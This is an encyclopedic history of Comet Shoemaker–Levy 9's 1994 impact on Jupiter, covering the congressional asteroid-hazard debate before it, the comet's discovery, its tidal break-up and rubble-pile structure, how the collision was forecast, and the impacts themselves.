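# The 1994 collision of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 with Jupiter and its effect on asteroid policy

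## The asteroid threat in science and in Congress before July 1994

Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 orbited Jupiter, broke into more than twenty pieces and struck the planet between 16 and 22 July 1994, on dates astronomers had predicted. In the same week, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to require NASA to catalogue the large comets and asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. Scientists' arguments had already had some effect in Congress, although people often credit the collision with achieving what years of argument had not. By the spring of 1993, the House had requested and received two NASA studies of the danger, one of them a costed plan for a search.

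### Asteroids, comets and the impact hazard

Asteroids are bodies of rock or metal that orbit the Sun, most of them between Mars and Jupiter. Comets contain much ice, which turns to gas near the Sun and makes them far brighter than asteroids of the same size. Both are rubble left over from the solar system's formation and attracted little attention until the late twentieth century, as Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022) note in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*. A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within 1.3 Earth–Sun distances of the Sun, the definition NASA administrator Charles Bolden gave Congress in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*. Writers of the early 1990s more often referred to Earth-crossing asteroids, a narrower group whose orbits cross Earth's. The impact hazard is the risk to people from asteroids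 and comets striking Earth.

Astronomers found the first Earth-crossing asteroid in 1932. Nine years later Fletcher Watson of Harvard used the three then known to estimate how often such bodies hit Earth, and in 1949 Ralph Baldwin argued that Earth must have been hit as heavily as the Moon. Few scientists pursued this work until the space age. Probes then photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and scientists used Apollo rocks to date parts of the lunar surface. By counting craters on ground of known age, they could estimate the rate of impacts on the Moon and, because it is so close, on Earth. The geologist Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's namesakes, and others showed that an impact, not a volcanic explosion, had formed Meteor Crater in Arizona. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs.

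It took longer for anyone to treat impacts as a present danger. NASA held a workshop on the question at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, chaired by Shoemaker. Its members compared the risk with that of other natural disasters, discussed how to find and destroy threatening objects, and drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who attended the workshop, later interviewed several of those involved and concluded in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that Shoemaker had taken on too much to finish the report. Chapman also attended many of the later meetings he describes, and his history is an unusually frank account by a participant. He and David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center described the workshop's findings for general readers in the last chapter of their 1989 book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*.

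The search remained tiny. Shoemaker and Eleanor Helin had begun the first systematic one in 1973, with telescopes on Palomar Mountain in California. By 1990 astronomers knew of 96 Earth-crossers, and Shoemaker estimated that more than a thousand at least half a mile across were still undiscovered. *Chapter 4*, NASA's historical survey of the searches, put the worldwide effort in 1992 at "fewer than a dozen full-time-equivalent workers".

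### The House request of 1990

The asteroid threat came to Congress's attention after a near miss. On 23 March 1989 an asteroid called 1989 FC passed less than 400,000 miles (about 640,000 km) from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. NASA announced that the asteroid would have hit Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier, and newspapers around the world repeated the claim. Chapman considers the announcement exaggerated because the asteroid's orbit does not exactly intersect Earth's and many other asteroids pass closer unseen. Three months later Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members on the hazard. One of them, Terry Dawson of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, became the topic's most persistent advocate among the staff.

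The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the professional society of aerospace engineers, addressed the threat the next spring in *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990). The paper opens with 1989 FC, whose impact it estimated would release 1,000 to 2,500 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). It recommended a systematic search, with a few more telescopes at $2–3 million each, and a separate study of ways to deflect or destroy an asteroid on a collision course. For deflection or destruction, it pointed to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence programme started by President Reagan. The AIAA then lobbied the House committee, which adopted both recommendations. This first step in Congress therefore also followed an astronomical event, though the passage of 1989 FC was much smaller than the 1994 collision.

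Dawson drafted the passage at the request of George Brown, a senior Democrat on the committee. The committee conceded that the chance of a large impact was extremely small, but because the consequences would be extremely large, it thought it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". It directed NASA to hold two workshops, within a year if possible. The first was to design a programme to find Earth-crossing asteroids at a much higher rate, and to set out its cost, schedule and equipment. The second was to define systems that could change an asteroid's orbit or destroy it.

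Accounts differ on the date of the request. Morrison's *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (1999) gives 1991 and describes the statement as enacted in NASA's authorization bill. NASA's *Chapter 1*, the introduction to the workshop members' own report, gives 26 September 1990, and the index entry in the Congressional Record's *Space Sciences* confirms that the committee filed its report on the NASA bill that day. The law that followed, the U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), is dated 16 November 1990 and has a Senate bill number. The request therefore dates from 1990, and the fiscal year in the law's title probably explains Morrison's date. The request's wording ("The Committee believes") is typical of a committee report, which accompanies a bill and which agencies usually heed, although it does not have the force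 of law.

Congress directs and funds federal agencies in two separate steps. An authorization sets what an agency may or must do, and often the most that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money. Different committees write the two, and Brown's committee wrote authorizations. The 1990 act is an authorization. Its stated purpose is "to authorize appropriations" to NASA, which permits spending but does not provide the money. An agency can therefore be ordered to do something without receiving funds for it, and must then use money it wanted for other work. This hardly mattered for a pair of workshops, but a network of new telescopes would need either an appropriation or NASA's willingness to pay for it with money from other science.

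### A plan for finding asteroids, and a quarrel over stopping them

Morrison chaired the first workshop, whose 24 members came from four continents and met three times between June and November 1991. They named their project the Spaceguard Survey, after a similar system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Their report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in early 1992.

An asteroid that will one day hit Earth usually passes nearby many times first, at intervals of a few years. If astronomers find it on one of those passes, they can calculate its path far ahead and will normally have several decades' notice of a collision. The members therefore proposed a census and stressed that it was not a last-minute warning system. They concentrated on asteroids more than 1 km across, because the impact of one could damage the climate and harvests of the whole planet. They put the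 chance of such a catastrophe within a lifetime very roughly at 1 in 10,000. They believed that about 2,000 asteroids of this size existed and that astronomers had found fewer than one in ten.

Seeing a dark body of that size at 200 million km requires a telescope with a mirror at least 2 m across. The members asked for six telescopes with 2.5 m mirrors and electronic detectors, which together would scan 6,000 square degrees every month, about a seventh of the sky. They calculated in NASA's report that this survey would find 91% of the dangerous large asteroids in 25 years. At the 1992 rate of discovery, a nearly complete census would have taken several centuries. The survey would give three months' warning or more for only 35% of large comets with long orbits, since most of these comets arrive from the outer solar system without having passed Earth in modern times.

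Each telescope would cost $8 million, including its detectors and computers, and six of them and a coordinating centre would cost $50 million. The members put the running costs at $8–10 million a year in one passage and $10–15 million in another, but their itemised figures for staff, the centre and follow-up observations add up to $13–16 million. They expected other countries to pay more than half of the total. They proposed new NASA spending of $3 million in fiscal 1993, rising to $8 million in 1997 and 1998.

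The second workshop met at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, on 14–16 January 1992. According to the *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*, participants reviewed ways to track an approaching object and send craft to inspect, land on, deflect or destroy it. Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb and an advocate of SDI, and his protégé Lowell Wood were prominent participants. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the laboratory, has argued in *What Can We Do About It?* that existing technology could meet most of the requirements and that the hazard justified spending about $50–100 million a year on detection and defence.

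The astronomers and the weapons scientists disagreed about which asteroids to worry about. Wood and his co-authors had argued that very small ones posed a great danger because they strike often. The sensible defence would then be a system like SDI, with interceptors ready to fire at short notice. Chapman and Morrison replied that such bodies burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere and that the danger lay in the rare large ones, for which a census would give decades to prepare. Their physics was better supported. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) cites numerical models in which rocky bodies less than about 50 m across mostly break up too high to do harm. Chapman had his name removed from the workshop's report. In debate with Teller, the astronomer Carl Sagan objected that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

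The organisers at Los Alamos kept reporters out, and reporters drew their own conclusions. The Cold War had just ended, and critics suspected that weapons laboratories wanted a new enemy and astronomers wanted new telescopes. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" The House had requested the two studies together, and ridicule of the second spread to the first.

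### The hearing of March 1993 and the position a year later

Johnson (1995) records in *Preparing for Planetary Defense* that both studies went to the House committee in March 1993. The committee's space subcommittee held a hearing on 24 March titled "The Threat of Large Earth-Orbit Crossing Asteroids". Astronomers date the discovery of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 to the same day.

Brown, by then chairman of the full committee, opened by acknowledging that for members new to the subject "the tendency is to be somewhat skeptical". No one's friends, relatives or constituents had ever died from an asteroid, he said, and the last really big one had probably struck hundreds of thousands of years ago. He defended the hearing by saying that congressional oversight might push the administration to act, and he hoped that all industrialised nations would join in a search. He said that finding and deflecting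 an asteroid big enough to cause a mass extinction would be one of the most important achievements in human history.

Morrison presented the Spaceguard plan. Wesley Huntress, NASA's head of space science, described the modest work already under way, and Chapman reads his testimony as a polite refusal of the larger programme. Chapman says that Huntress saw asteroid searches as competing with the basic research he favoured, and that NASA gave Congress shortened, "watered-down" versions of the two reports, printed few copies and issued no press release. This is only one side's account of Huntress's motives, but the budget lends it some support. In 1992 NASA had invited proposals for improved searches with a reported $1.5 million to award, but less than $500,000 remained when it made the awards in 1993. The Spaceguard members had asked for six times as much for that year. When Morrison testified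 to the House again nine years later, in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), he recalled "very little recognition or support outside this committee".

Money was also unlikely to appear in early 1994. At a hearing that April, Ralph Hall of Texas, the chairman of the space subcommittee, warned that NASA's largest science projects might have to survive individual votes on the House floor because of worry about the federal deficit, according to *Hall Cautions NASA about Space Science Budget* (1994), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics. The year before, the space station had escaped cancellation by a single vote. The search for asteroids also had no deadline. The 1990 request had set a date for the studies but not for a census, and the 25 years in the Spaceguard report was a nonbinding estimate of what six telescopes could do. A ten-year limit first appeared in a House bill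 in the week of the collision.

The subject also lacked respectability, including among scientists. They had been wary of claims about cosmic catastrophes since 1950, when Immanuel Velikovsky published a bestseller about planets careering past Earth. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper by Chapman and Morrison on the present-day impact hazard, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs. On appeal, they allowed the pair a poster but no talk. *Science* later rejected their technical article without sending it to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in early 1994.

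Politicians also had reasons to avoid the subject. Columnists and humorists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle when he raised the impact hazard in a speech to the AIAA. Advocates came to call this reaction the "giggle factor". Most accounts of it are retrospective. Don Yeomans of NASA, quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013), remembered people laughing and asking "when was the last time?" An essay from nearer the time, which cites work from 1993 and which the website Cosmic Tusk reposted in *Random Tusks*, already uses the phrase and observes that elected officials were not receiving floods of letters about asteroids. Scientists had contributed to the indifference. Sagan and Ostro (1994) wrote after the comet struck that, until recently, most scientists had responded to the question by reassuring people that a collision was improbable.

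Public opinion is harder to establish. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, had 200 University of Oregon students surveyed shortly after *Newsweek* put the hazard on its cover in November 1992. Only about a quarter had heard of the hazard. (Chapman later gave this as a quarter of "the public", which a sample of students cannot show.) After reading a briefing, the students ranked asteroid impact 14th of 24 hazards for the risk to Americans, above air travel and below earthquakes. They gave modest support to a search and considerable opposition to weapons in space, even for deflecting an asteroid. These responses are far from mockery, and they suggest that the search was easier to defend than the interceptors.

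Morrison and two colleagues reported these results in August 1993 and listed reasons why people might never care enough to pay for a search. One was that, according to research on floods and earthquakes, people usually act to reduce the risk of a natural disaster only after they have lived through one, and nobody alive had lived through a large impact. But by then astronomers expected the new comet to hit Jupiter the following July. The three were sure that the collision would draw attention to the hazard on Earth, but thought the response might range from demands for public action to "incredulity that anyone could be concerned about such unlikely events".

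## How the comet was found, why it had broken up and how its collision was predicted

### Discovery at Palomar

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy photographed the comet from Palomar Mountain on 24 March 1993, the day of the House hearing. They found it by accident while searching for near-Earth objects with a telescope only 0.46 m across, according to *The Discovery and Early Study of Shoemaker-Levy 9*, written in the months before the impacts. Harrington and colleagues (2004) credit Carolyn Shoemaker with spotting it on the photographs. It was the team's ninth discovery of a comet with an orbital period under 200 years, hence the 9 in its name.

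The discovery announcement, reprinted in The Astronomer's *Electronic Circular No 720* (1993), describes the comet as a dense bar with a faint tail and no bright centre. Most comets look like a bright point inside a haze. The bar was about one arc minute long, a thirtieth of the apparent width of the Moon. According to the comet historian Gary Kronk, the discoverers later said their first impression was that the comet looked "squashed".

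Two nights later James Scotti confirmed the discovery with the Spacewatch telescope, which the University of Arizona used to search for asteroids. He saw at least five bright spots in a narrow train. On 27 March Jane Luu and David Jewitt photographed the comet with a much larger telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii and counted as many as 17 separate nuclei. Astronomers eventually counted 21. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that computed most of the impact forecasts, lettered the fragments A to W, leaving out I and O. Fragments J and M later faded from view, while P and Q each turned out to be two pieces.

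### An orbit around Jupiter

Brian Marsden ran the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, through which astronomers announce discoveries. He noticed that the comet was only four degrees from Jupiter in the sky and that its motion suggested it was about as far from Earth as the planet was. A close encounter with Jupiter could explain why the comet was in pieces, but Marsden needed to know its orbit to confirm this.

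Astronomers calculate an orbit from a series of accurate positions, and a longer series gives a better orbit. At first they had few positions, and the comet had no centre to measure. Chodas and Yeomans, in *The orbital motion and impact circumstances of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9*, recall that observers agreed to measure the middle of the bar of fragments. This was imprecise, since different observers saw different lengths of the bar, but it allowed amateurs with small telescopes to contribute, and they supplied a large share of the early measurements.

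Marsden published a first orbit on 27 March. He assumed a recent encounter with Jupiter and calculated that the comet had passed about 6 million km from the planet in late July 1992. A week later, with more positions, he found that the comet appeared to be circling Jupiter rather than the Sun. This was surprising, though astronomers already knew of several comets that Jupiter had captured for a time. Later measurements showed that the encounter had been much closer. On 7 July 1992 the comet had passed 1.3 Jupiter radii from the planet's centre, about 25,000 km above the clouds.

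The orbit was a long, thin ellipse that the comet completed in about two years. An article in Caltech's magazine explained before the impacts that the far end of the orbit was some 50 million km from Jupiter, where the Sun pulled on the comet about as strongly as the planet did. The Sun could therefore change the orbit considerably from one circuit to the next. On the circuit before 1992, the comet had probably come no closer to Jupiter than about 9 million km, which is why it had stayed in one piece. The next close approach after 1992 would bring it within about 37,000 km of Jupiter's centre, which is less than the planet's radius of 71,400 km, so the comet would hit the planet.

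To find out when Jupiter had captured the comet, Chodas and Yeomans calculated its orbit backwards in time. The orbit was chaotic, so a small error in the starting position almost triples in about ten years. They therefore followed 1,000 slightly different orbits, all consistent with the observations, and used fragment K, near the middle of the train, as a stand-in for the unbroken comet. The most likely date of capture was 1929, give or take nine years, with a probability of 72%. In 9% of the runs the comet was still circling Jupiter in 1850, when the calculation stopped. Benner and McKinnon, in *On the Orbital Evolution and Origin of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9*, also concluded that it had orbited Jupiter for most of the century, the longest temporary capture then known. Nobody had noticed it during that time, and three astronomers could not find it on a 90-minute exposure of the area around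 Jupiter from March 1992, four months before the break-up.

### Tidal disruption

Gravity weakens with distance, so Jupiter pulled harder on the near side of the comet than on its far side, which stretched the comet along the line towards the planet. Tidal disruption occurs when this stretching overcomes what holds a body together. For a comet, that can be its own gravity, the strength of its material, or both.

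The size of the effect follows from Newton's law. Take a comet of radius r and density ρ, at a distance d from the centre of a planet of mass M. The planet accelerates the comet's centre by GM/d², where G is the gravitational constant. Between the comet's centre and its surface, that acceleration changes by about 2GMr/d³. Because d is cubed, a comet twice as far away undergoes only an eighth of the stretching. The stress inside the comet, meaning the force on each square metre, is this difference multiplied by the mass behind each square metre, which is about ρr. Leaving aside numerical factors, which depend on the comet's shape and material, the tidal stress is roughly

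GMρr²/d³

Jupiter's mass is 1.9 × 10^27 kg, so GM is 1.27 × 10^17 m³/s². At 1.3 Jupiter radii, d is 9.3 × 10^7 m. For a comet 1.5 km in diameter, r is 750 m, and a reasonable density is 500 kg/m³, half that of water. The stress is then

(1.27 × 10^17 × 500 × 750²) / (9.3 × 10^7)³ ≈ 44 pascals

On Earth, a 4.5 kg weight spread over a square metre exerts the same pressure.

The comet's own gravity was too weak to hold it together against even this tidal pull. Gravity at the surface of such a comet is about 1.0 × 10^-4 m/s², roughly a hundred thousand times weaker than on Earth, and the tidal acceleration was about 2.4 × 10^-4 m/s². Both increase in proportion to the comet's radius, so the comparison depends only on the comet's density and its distance from the planet. Shortly before the discovery, Sridhar and Tremaine had calculated how close a fluid body held together only by gravity can pass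 a planet without losing material. *Numerical modeling of the disruption of Comet D/1993 F2 Shoemaker-Levy 9* (Movshovitz, Asphaug and Korycansky, 2012) gives their limit as 1.05 × (M/ρ)^(1/3), where M is the planet's mass and ρ is the body's density. For a density of 500 kg/m³, this is about 2.3 Jupiter radii, and the comet had passed well inside it.

A strong enough material would still have held the comet together. Laboratory samples of ice withstand a pull of about 2 million pascals. Large blocks are weaker, and in *Shoemaker-Levy 9 and the Tidal Disruption of Comets*, Benz and Asphaug put the strength of a block the size of a large comet at between 9,000 and 150,000 pascals. Even the lower figure is about 200 times the stress in the example. The stress increases with the square of the radius, so a comet 9 km across, as some astronomers believed this one to be, would have experienced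 about 1,600 pascals, which solid ice would also have survived. But Solarviews' *The Fragmentation of Comets* gives the typical strength of comets as only about 100 pascals. According to the same article, astronomers had seen about 25 comets split over two centuries. One of them, Comet Brooks 2, had split after passing about two Jupiter radii from the planet's centre in 1886.

### A pile of rubble

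The low stress shows that the comet was weak, but not that it was a pile of separate pieces, because a very fragile solid body would also have broken. The number of fragments rules out a solid body. Movshovitz and colleagues recount that in 1996 Erik Asphaug and Willy Benz simulated solid comets of various strengths passing Jupiter and found that each cracked in half at its weakest flaw, which relieved the stress. The halves were smaller, so the tide strained them less, and they had fewer weak flaws, so they needed more stress to break. By the time the stress could build up again, the comet was already moving away from the planet. However weak it was, a solid comet could split once or twice in this way, but not into more than twenty pieces.

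Two years earlier, Asphaug and Benz (1994) had already proposed an alternative in *Density of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 deduced by modelling breakup*. They treated the comet as a loose collection of many grains held together only by gravity. Jupiter's tide stretched it into a long column, and as the column moved away from the planet, gravity pulled neighbouring grains into clumps. The fragments in the photographs were therefore probably new piles of rubble that had formed within hours of the encounter, rather than chunks of the original comet. Benz said in a press release by Stiles (1994) that "the usual large, homogeneous dirty snowball model would not work".

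The number of clumps depends on the comet's density. A dense comet has enough gravity to pull itself back into one or two large bodies, while one with very low density scatters into individual grains without forming clumps. Asphaug and Benz obtained a chain like the real one only for average densities between 0.3 and 0.7 g/cm³. The length of the chain indicated the comet's size. Their best match, about 20 pieces of similar size, came from a comet 1.5 km in diameter with a density of 0.5 g/cm³, the values used in the worked example above.

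This estimate assumes that the comet was not spinning, and nobody knows whether it was. In the 1996 simulations, a comet with two-thirds of the diameter and one and a half times the density produced a similar chain if it turned once every nine hours in the same direction as its path around Jupiter. Spin in the opposite direction left a large central clump, which no one had seen. Paul Weissman of JPL, who had been one of the first to suggest that comets are rubble piles, asked in a commentary that NASA has posted whether the grains in each clump had settled into a single body or were still swarming around one another. He thought that single solid bodies had not formed, because some fragments had split far from Jupiter and others had disappeared.

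Later simulations have supported the idea that the comet was a rubble pile but lowered the estimate of its density. The first models used spheres, which roll past one another easily. In 2012, Movshovitz and colleagues replaced them with thousands of irregular, angular blocks, which lock together and help the comet to resist Jupiter's tide. For the comet to break up as it did, its own gravity then had to be weaker, so the best estimate of its density fell to 0.3–0.4 g/cm³. *Tidal distortion and disruption of rubble-pile bodies revisited* (2020), which used spheres with added resistance to rolling, gave an even lower density of 0.2–0.3 g/cm³. The estimated diameter has changed much less, and a simulation in *Investigating tidal stripping of a pre-existing moon* (2026) still takes 1.5 km as its starting point.

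### The dispute over the comet's size

In 1993 and 1994 many astronomers thought the comet had been much larger. Zdenek Sekanina of JPL, working with Chodas and Yeomans, estimated that it had been at least 9 km across, about as big as Halley's Comet. They argued first from the brightness of the fragments. In Hubble Space Telescope images, the 11 brightest reflected as much sunlight as solid spheres 2.5 to 4.3 km across would if they were as dark as other comets. But dust around a fragment also reflects sunlight, and counting any of it as solid surface makes the estimated diameter too large.

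Sekanina, Chodas and Yeomans also argued that the pieces began to move independently later than Scotti and Jay Melosh had assumed. They matched the changing angle of the train and concluded that the pieces had kept colliding until about two hours after the closest approach to Jupiter. Scotti and Melosh had put the start of independent motion at closest approach, where a small difference in position leads to a large difference in orbit, so a comet 2 km across was enough to explain the length of the train. Two hours later the pieces were farther from Jupiter, and the same spread of orbits required a wider comet.

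Sekanina also disagreed about the number of original fragments. He argued in *Tidal breakup of the nucleus of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9* that the encounter had produced only 10 to 12 major pieces, and that the rest had broken off later. He had evidence of at least one late split, since fragment Q2 probably separated from Q1 in March or April 1993, around the time the comet was discovered. Even 10 pieces, however, are more than a solid comet would have produced in the simulations.

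The dispute over the comet's size mattered greatly for forecasts of how visible the impacts would be, because a comet 9 km across has more than 200 times the volume of one 1.5 km across. Later evidence better supports the smaller estimate. According to Movshovitz and colleagues, fragments of the size that Asphaug and Benz proposed agree well with the heat that the Galileo spacecraft measured from the impacts.

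In early 1994, astronomers were not certain that the object was a comet. Nobody had detected any gas coming from it. According to *The Discovery and Early Study of Shoemaker-Levy 9*, the only direct evidence that it was a comet was how easily it had broken up, since astronomers did not think asteroids were so fragile.

### Forecasting the collision

By May 1993 observers had followed the comet long enough to calculate its future path. A circular from the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, *Periodic Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 (1993e)*, reports almost 200 positions, about a quarter of them from the previous month, notably from observers in Japan and Austria. The Japanese astronomer Syuichi Nakano computed an orbit on 18 May that took the comet within 45,000 km of Jupiter's centre on 25 July 1994. Marsden sent the latest positions to Chodas and Yeomans on 21 May. They confirmed the result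 and put the probability of a collision at about 50%. Marsden announced the possible collision the next day.

Every measured position contains a small error, which means that many slightly different orbits fit the same measurements. The probability of a collision is the share of these orbits that hit the planet, with better-fitting orbits weighted more heavily. Chodas and Yeomans had just added this calculation to their software for a study of the hazard from near-Earth objects. New positions ruled out more of the orbits that missed, and the probability rose to 64% within a few days and to 95% a week later. It was above 99% for the major fragments by October and above 99.99% for all the large ones in December, after the comet had emerged from behind the Sun.

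Astronomers were sure that the comet would hit Jupiter long before they knew exactly when. In October 1993 they expected the middle of the train of fragments to arrive on 21 July 1994. The forecast moved by 18 hours in November, when they stopped measuring the middle of the train and computed separate orbits for the brightest fragments. It moved by almost another day in December, to 19 July. Astronomers had known by June 1993 that the comet would hit the side of Jupiter facing away from Earth. The December orbits moved the predicted impact sites to within 5 to 10 degrees of the planet's visible edge and well into the Galileo spacecraft's view.

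The fragments would arrive one after another over more than five days, because each was on a slightly different orbit. The pieces closest to Jupiter at the break-up had the shortest orbits and returned first. Chodas and Yeomans compare the fragments to a handful of pebbles thrown upwards at different speeds, where the slowest comes down first.

Predicting the time of each impact required many more measurements, and observers supplied about 3,200. One set from Arizona fitted badly because the California earthquake of January 1994 had shaken the telescope. Star catalogues caused a more persistent error. Astronomers measure a comet's position relative to background stars, and the catalogue most of them used misplaced the stars in some parts of the sky. Between March and the end of May 1994 the predicted times became about an hour later, and by early July they had become 30 to 50 minutes earlier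 again. These shifts exceeded the stated uncertainties, which allowed for random errors but not for errors that shifted all the positions in the same direction.

Chodas and Yeomans issued their last forecast four hours before the first impact, with an uncertainty of three to five minutes for most fragments. The impacts came on average seven minutes late. Fragment A, due just before 20:00 Universal Time on 16 July, struck at about 20:10. The stated uncertainty was therefore somewhat too small, but the delays made little difference to observers. Galileo's observations had to be programmed in advance, but they covered 20 to 60 minutes around each predicted time, and only one impact fell outside its window.

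Astronomers had almost fourteen months between Marsden's announcement and the first impact to reserve telescopes around the world and program spacecraft. Kelly Fast, who observed the impacts from Hawaii and later managed NASA's asteroid search, says in NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* that the notice "was really essential". Journalists and broadcasters also had a date to plan for, which they rarely have for a natural disaster.

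The advance notice was equally important for the astronomers' credibility. Their warnings about Earth concerned impacts that might not happen for centuries, but this time they had named the planet and the month more than a year ahead. In the last seven months before the impact, they posted more than a dozen sets of predictions on an electronic bulletin board at the University of Maryland, where other astronomers could compare them with what happened. If the comet had missed, the failure would have been just as public. They were much less certain that any effects of the collision would be visible from Earth.

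## What happened at Jupiter between 16 and 22 July 1994

### What astronomers expected to see

Forecasts of the collision ranged from giant explosions to almost nothing. The headline of Physics Today's *Astronomers are Poised for the 'Crash of 1994'* (June 1994) ended with "Boom Or Bust?", and The Christian Science Monitor's *When a Comet Hits a Planet* predicted either one of the greatest astronomical events of the century or "one of the biggest fizzles". Astronomers knew the fragments' speed, so the only unknown in the energy of each impact was the fragment's mass. How visible the impact would be also depended on how deep the fragment got before it broke up, and therefore on its strength. Nobody knew the mass or the strength of any fragment.

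The location of the impacts made them harder to see. Harrington, de Pater and colleagues (2004), in *Lessons from Shoemaker-Levy 9 about Jupiter and Planetary Impacts*, a review of ten years of research, put the impact points 3.4 to 8.8 degrees beyond the edge of the disc visible from Earth. Material thrown up there would come into view only if it rose above the planet's curved edge. On a sphere of radius R, the height needed at an angle θ beyond the edge is

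R × (1/cos θ − 1)

Given Jupiter's radius of 71,400 km, material had to rise about 130 km above the impact site nearest the planet's visible edge, and about 850 km above the farthest, to be seen from Earth. Meteors burning up in the atmosphere would mostly stay hidden, but an explosion that threw debris far into space could be seen.

*Mass and penetration depth of Shoemaker-Levy 9 fragments from time-resolved photometry* (1994), by Boslough, Crawford and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, reports a simulation of the first 100 seconds of an impact. The researchers predicted that the fireball from a fragment 3 km across would rise into view in less than a minute. They also proposed estimating each fragment's mass from the time its fireball took to appear.

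Paul Weissman predicted a "cosmic fizzle" in *Nature* on 14 July, two days before the first impact. He used Asphaug and Benz's rubble-pile model and assumed that each fragment was a loose cluster of snowballs about 50 m across. In the text that NASA has posted, he argued that Jupiter's gravity would pull the clusters apart again as they approached. The planet's rotation would spread the snowballs out further, and each would burn up high in the atmosphere. He put the energy of each burst at about 30 megatons, which is what a 50 m ball with the density of water carries at 60 km/s. Other researchers had predicted single explosions of 100,000 megatons.

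Benz, whose model Weissman was using, said in the press release by Stiles that some simulations assumed solid balls of ice about 2 km across, whereas the fragments in his model were smaller and looser. He therefore expected a somewhat smaller explosion, higher in the atmosphere, but still an explosion.

### Which fragments exploded

On 16 July, Hubble photographed a plume from the first impact, that of fragment A, above the edge of Jupiter, and a dark mark soon rotated into view. Fragment G struck on 18 July and left one of the largest scars. The last fragment, W, struck just after 08:00 Universal Time on 22 July. Two astronomers recorded it with an infrared telescope at the South Pole, according to The Moscow Times' *Wealth of Knowledge Left in Comet's Trail*.

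Harrington and colleagues count at least 16 impacts, whereas popular accounts often give 21, one for each fragment. Fragments F, J, P1, P2 and T had disappeared before they reached the planet, and nobody reported any effect from them. According to *Earth-based observations of impact phenomena*, none of the fragments that had drifted out of the main line by May 1994 produced a significant signal.

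Nearly every large telescope on Earth observed the impacts. Hubble, whose faulty optics astronauts had corrected the previous December, observed them for about 140 orbits. The Galileo spacecraft was about 240 million km from Jupiter and had the only direct view of the points of impact. It stored its measurements, including those of the first seconds, on tape and sent selected portions to Earth over the following months.

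### Entry and break-up

The larger impacts all followed the same course. A fragment entered the atmosphere at about 61 km/s, about 43 degrees from the vertical, at about 44 degrees south. The dust around it arrived first and burned up as meteors, high enough for telescopes on Earth to detect a faint glow over the planet's edge for up to 90 seconds. About 40 seconds after the glow began, Galileo recorded a bright flash from the fragment itself.

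Jupiter's atmosphere crushed the comet's fragments. The pressure on the front of a fast-moving body is roughly the density of the gas multiplied by the square of the body's speed. Where Jupiter's atmospheric pressure is 1 bar, about the same as at sea level on Earth, the gas density is about 0.17 kg/m³. The pressure on a fragment there would be about 600 million pascals, millions of times the typical strength of a comet. Fragments broke up and evaporated within about 10 seconds, according to *Plume Development of the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Comet Impact* (2011). Calculated temperatures along the entry path reached 30,000 to 40,000 K.

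No instrument measured how deep the fragments went, and simulations gave different depths. For a body 1 km across, Harrington and colleagues report predictions ranging from about 50 km to 300 km below the 1-bar level. *Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Modeling* (Korycansky, Harrington and colleagues, 2006) presents the best-resolved calculation, a three-dimensional simulation of a 1 km ball of porous ice. The atmosphere tore the ball apart about 40 km below the 1-bar level, but the debris had enough momentum to continue downwards. On average, half of the energy had gone into the atmosphere by a depth of about 70 km. That depth varied by 14 km or so between runs, because changes as small as 0.1% in the initial speed altered how the ball broke up.

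Galileo's camera caught flashes from fragments K, N and W, each about five seconds long. Chapman, Merline and colleagues (1995), in *Preliminary results of Galileo direct imaging of S-L 9 impacts*, found that the flashes amounted to only a few per cent of Jupiter's total light at the wavelengths the camera used. They were similar in brightness, although K was one of the largest fragments and N left the smallest scar, so the brightness of the first flash was a poor guide to a fragment's size. The effect could be stronger in ultraviolet light. Hord, Pryor and colleagues (1995), in *Direct observations of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 fragment G impact*, measured a 20% brightening of the whole planet when G struck.

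### Fireball and plume

The fragment left a channel of hot, thin gas through the atmosphere. A mixture of vaporised comet and heated air expanded explosively and rushed back up this channel at more than 10 km/s. Boslough (1995), in *Numerical modeling of Shoemaker-Levy 9 impacts*, calls this material a fireball while it glows and a plume once it has expanded and cooled, though there is no sharp boundary between the two.

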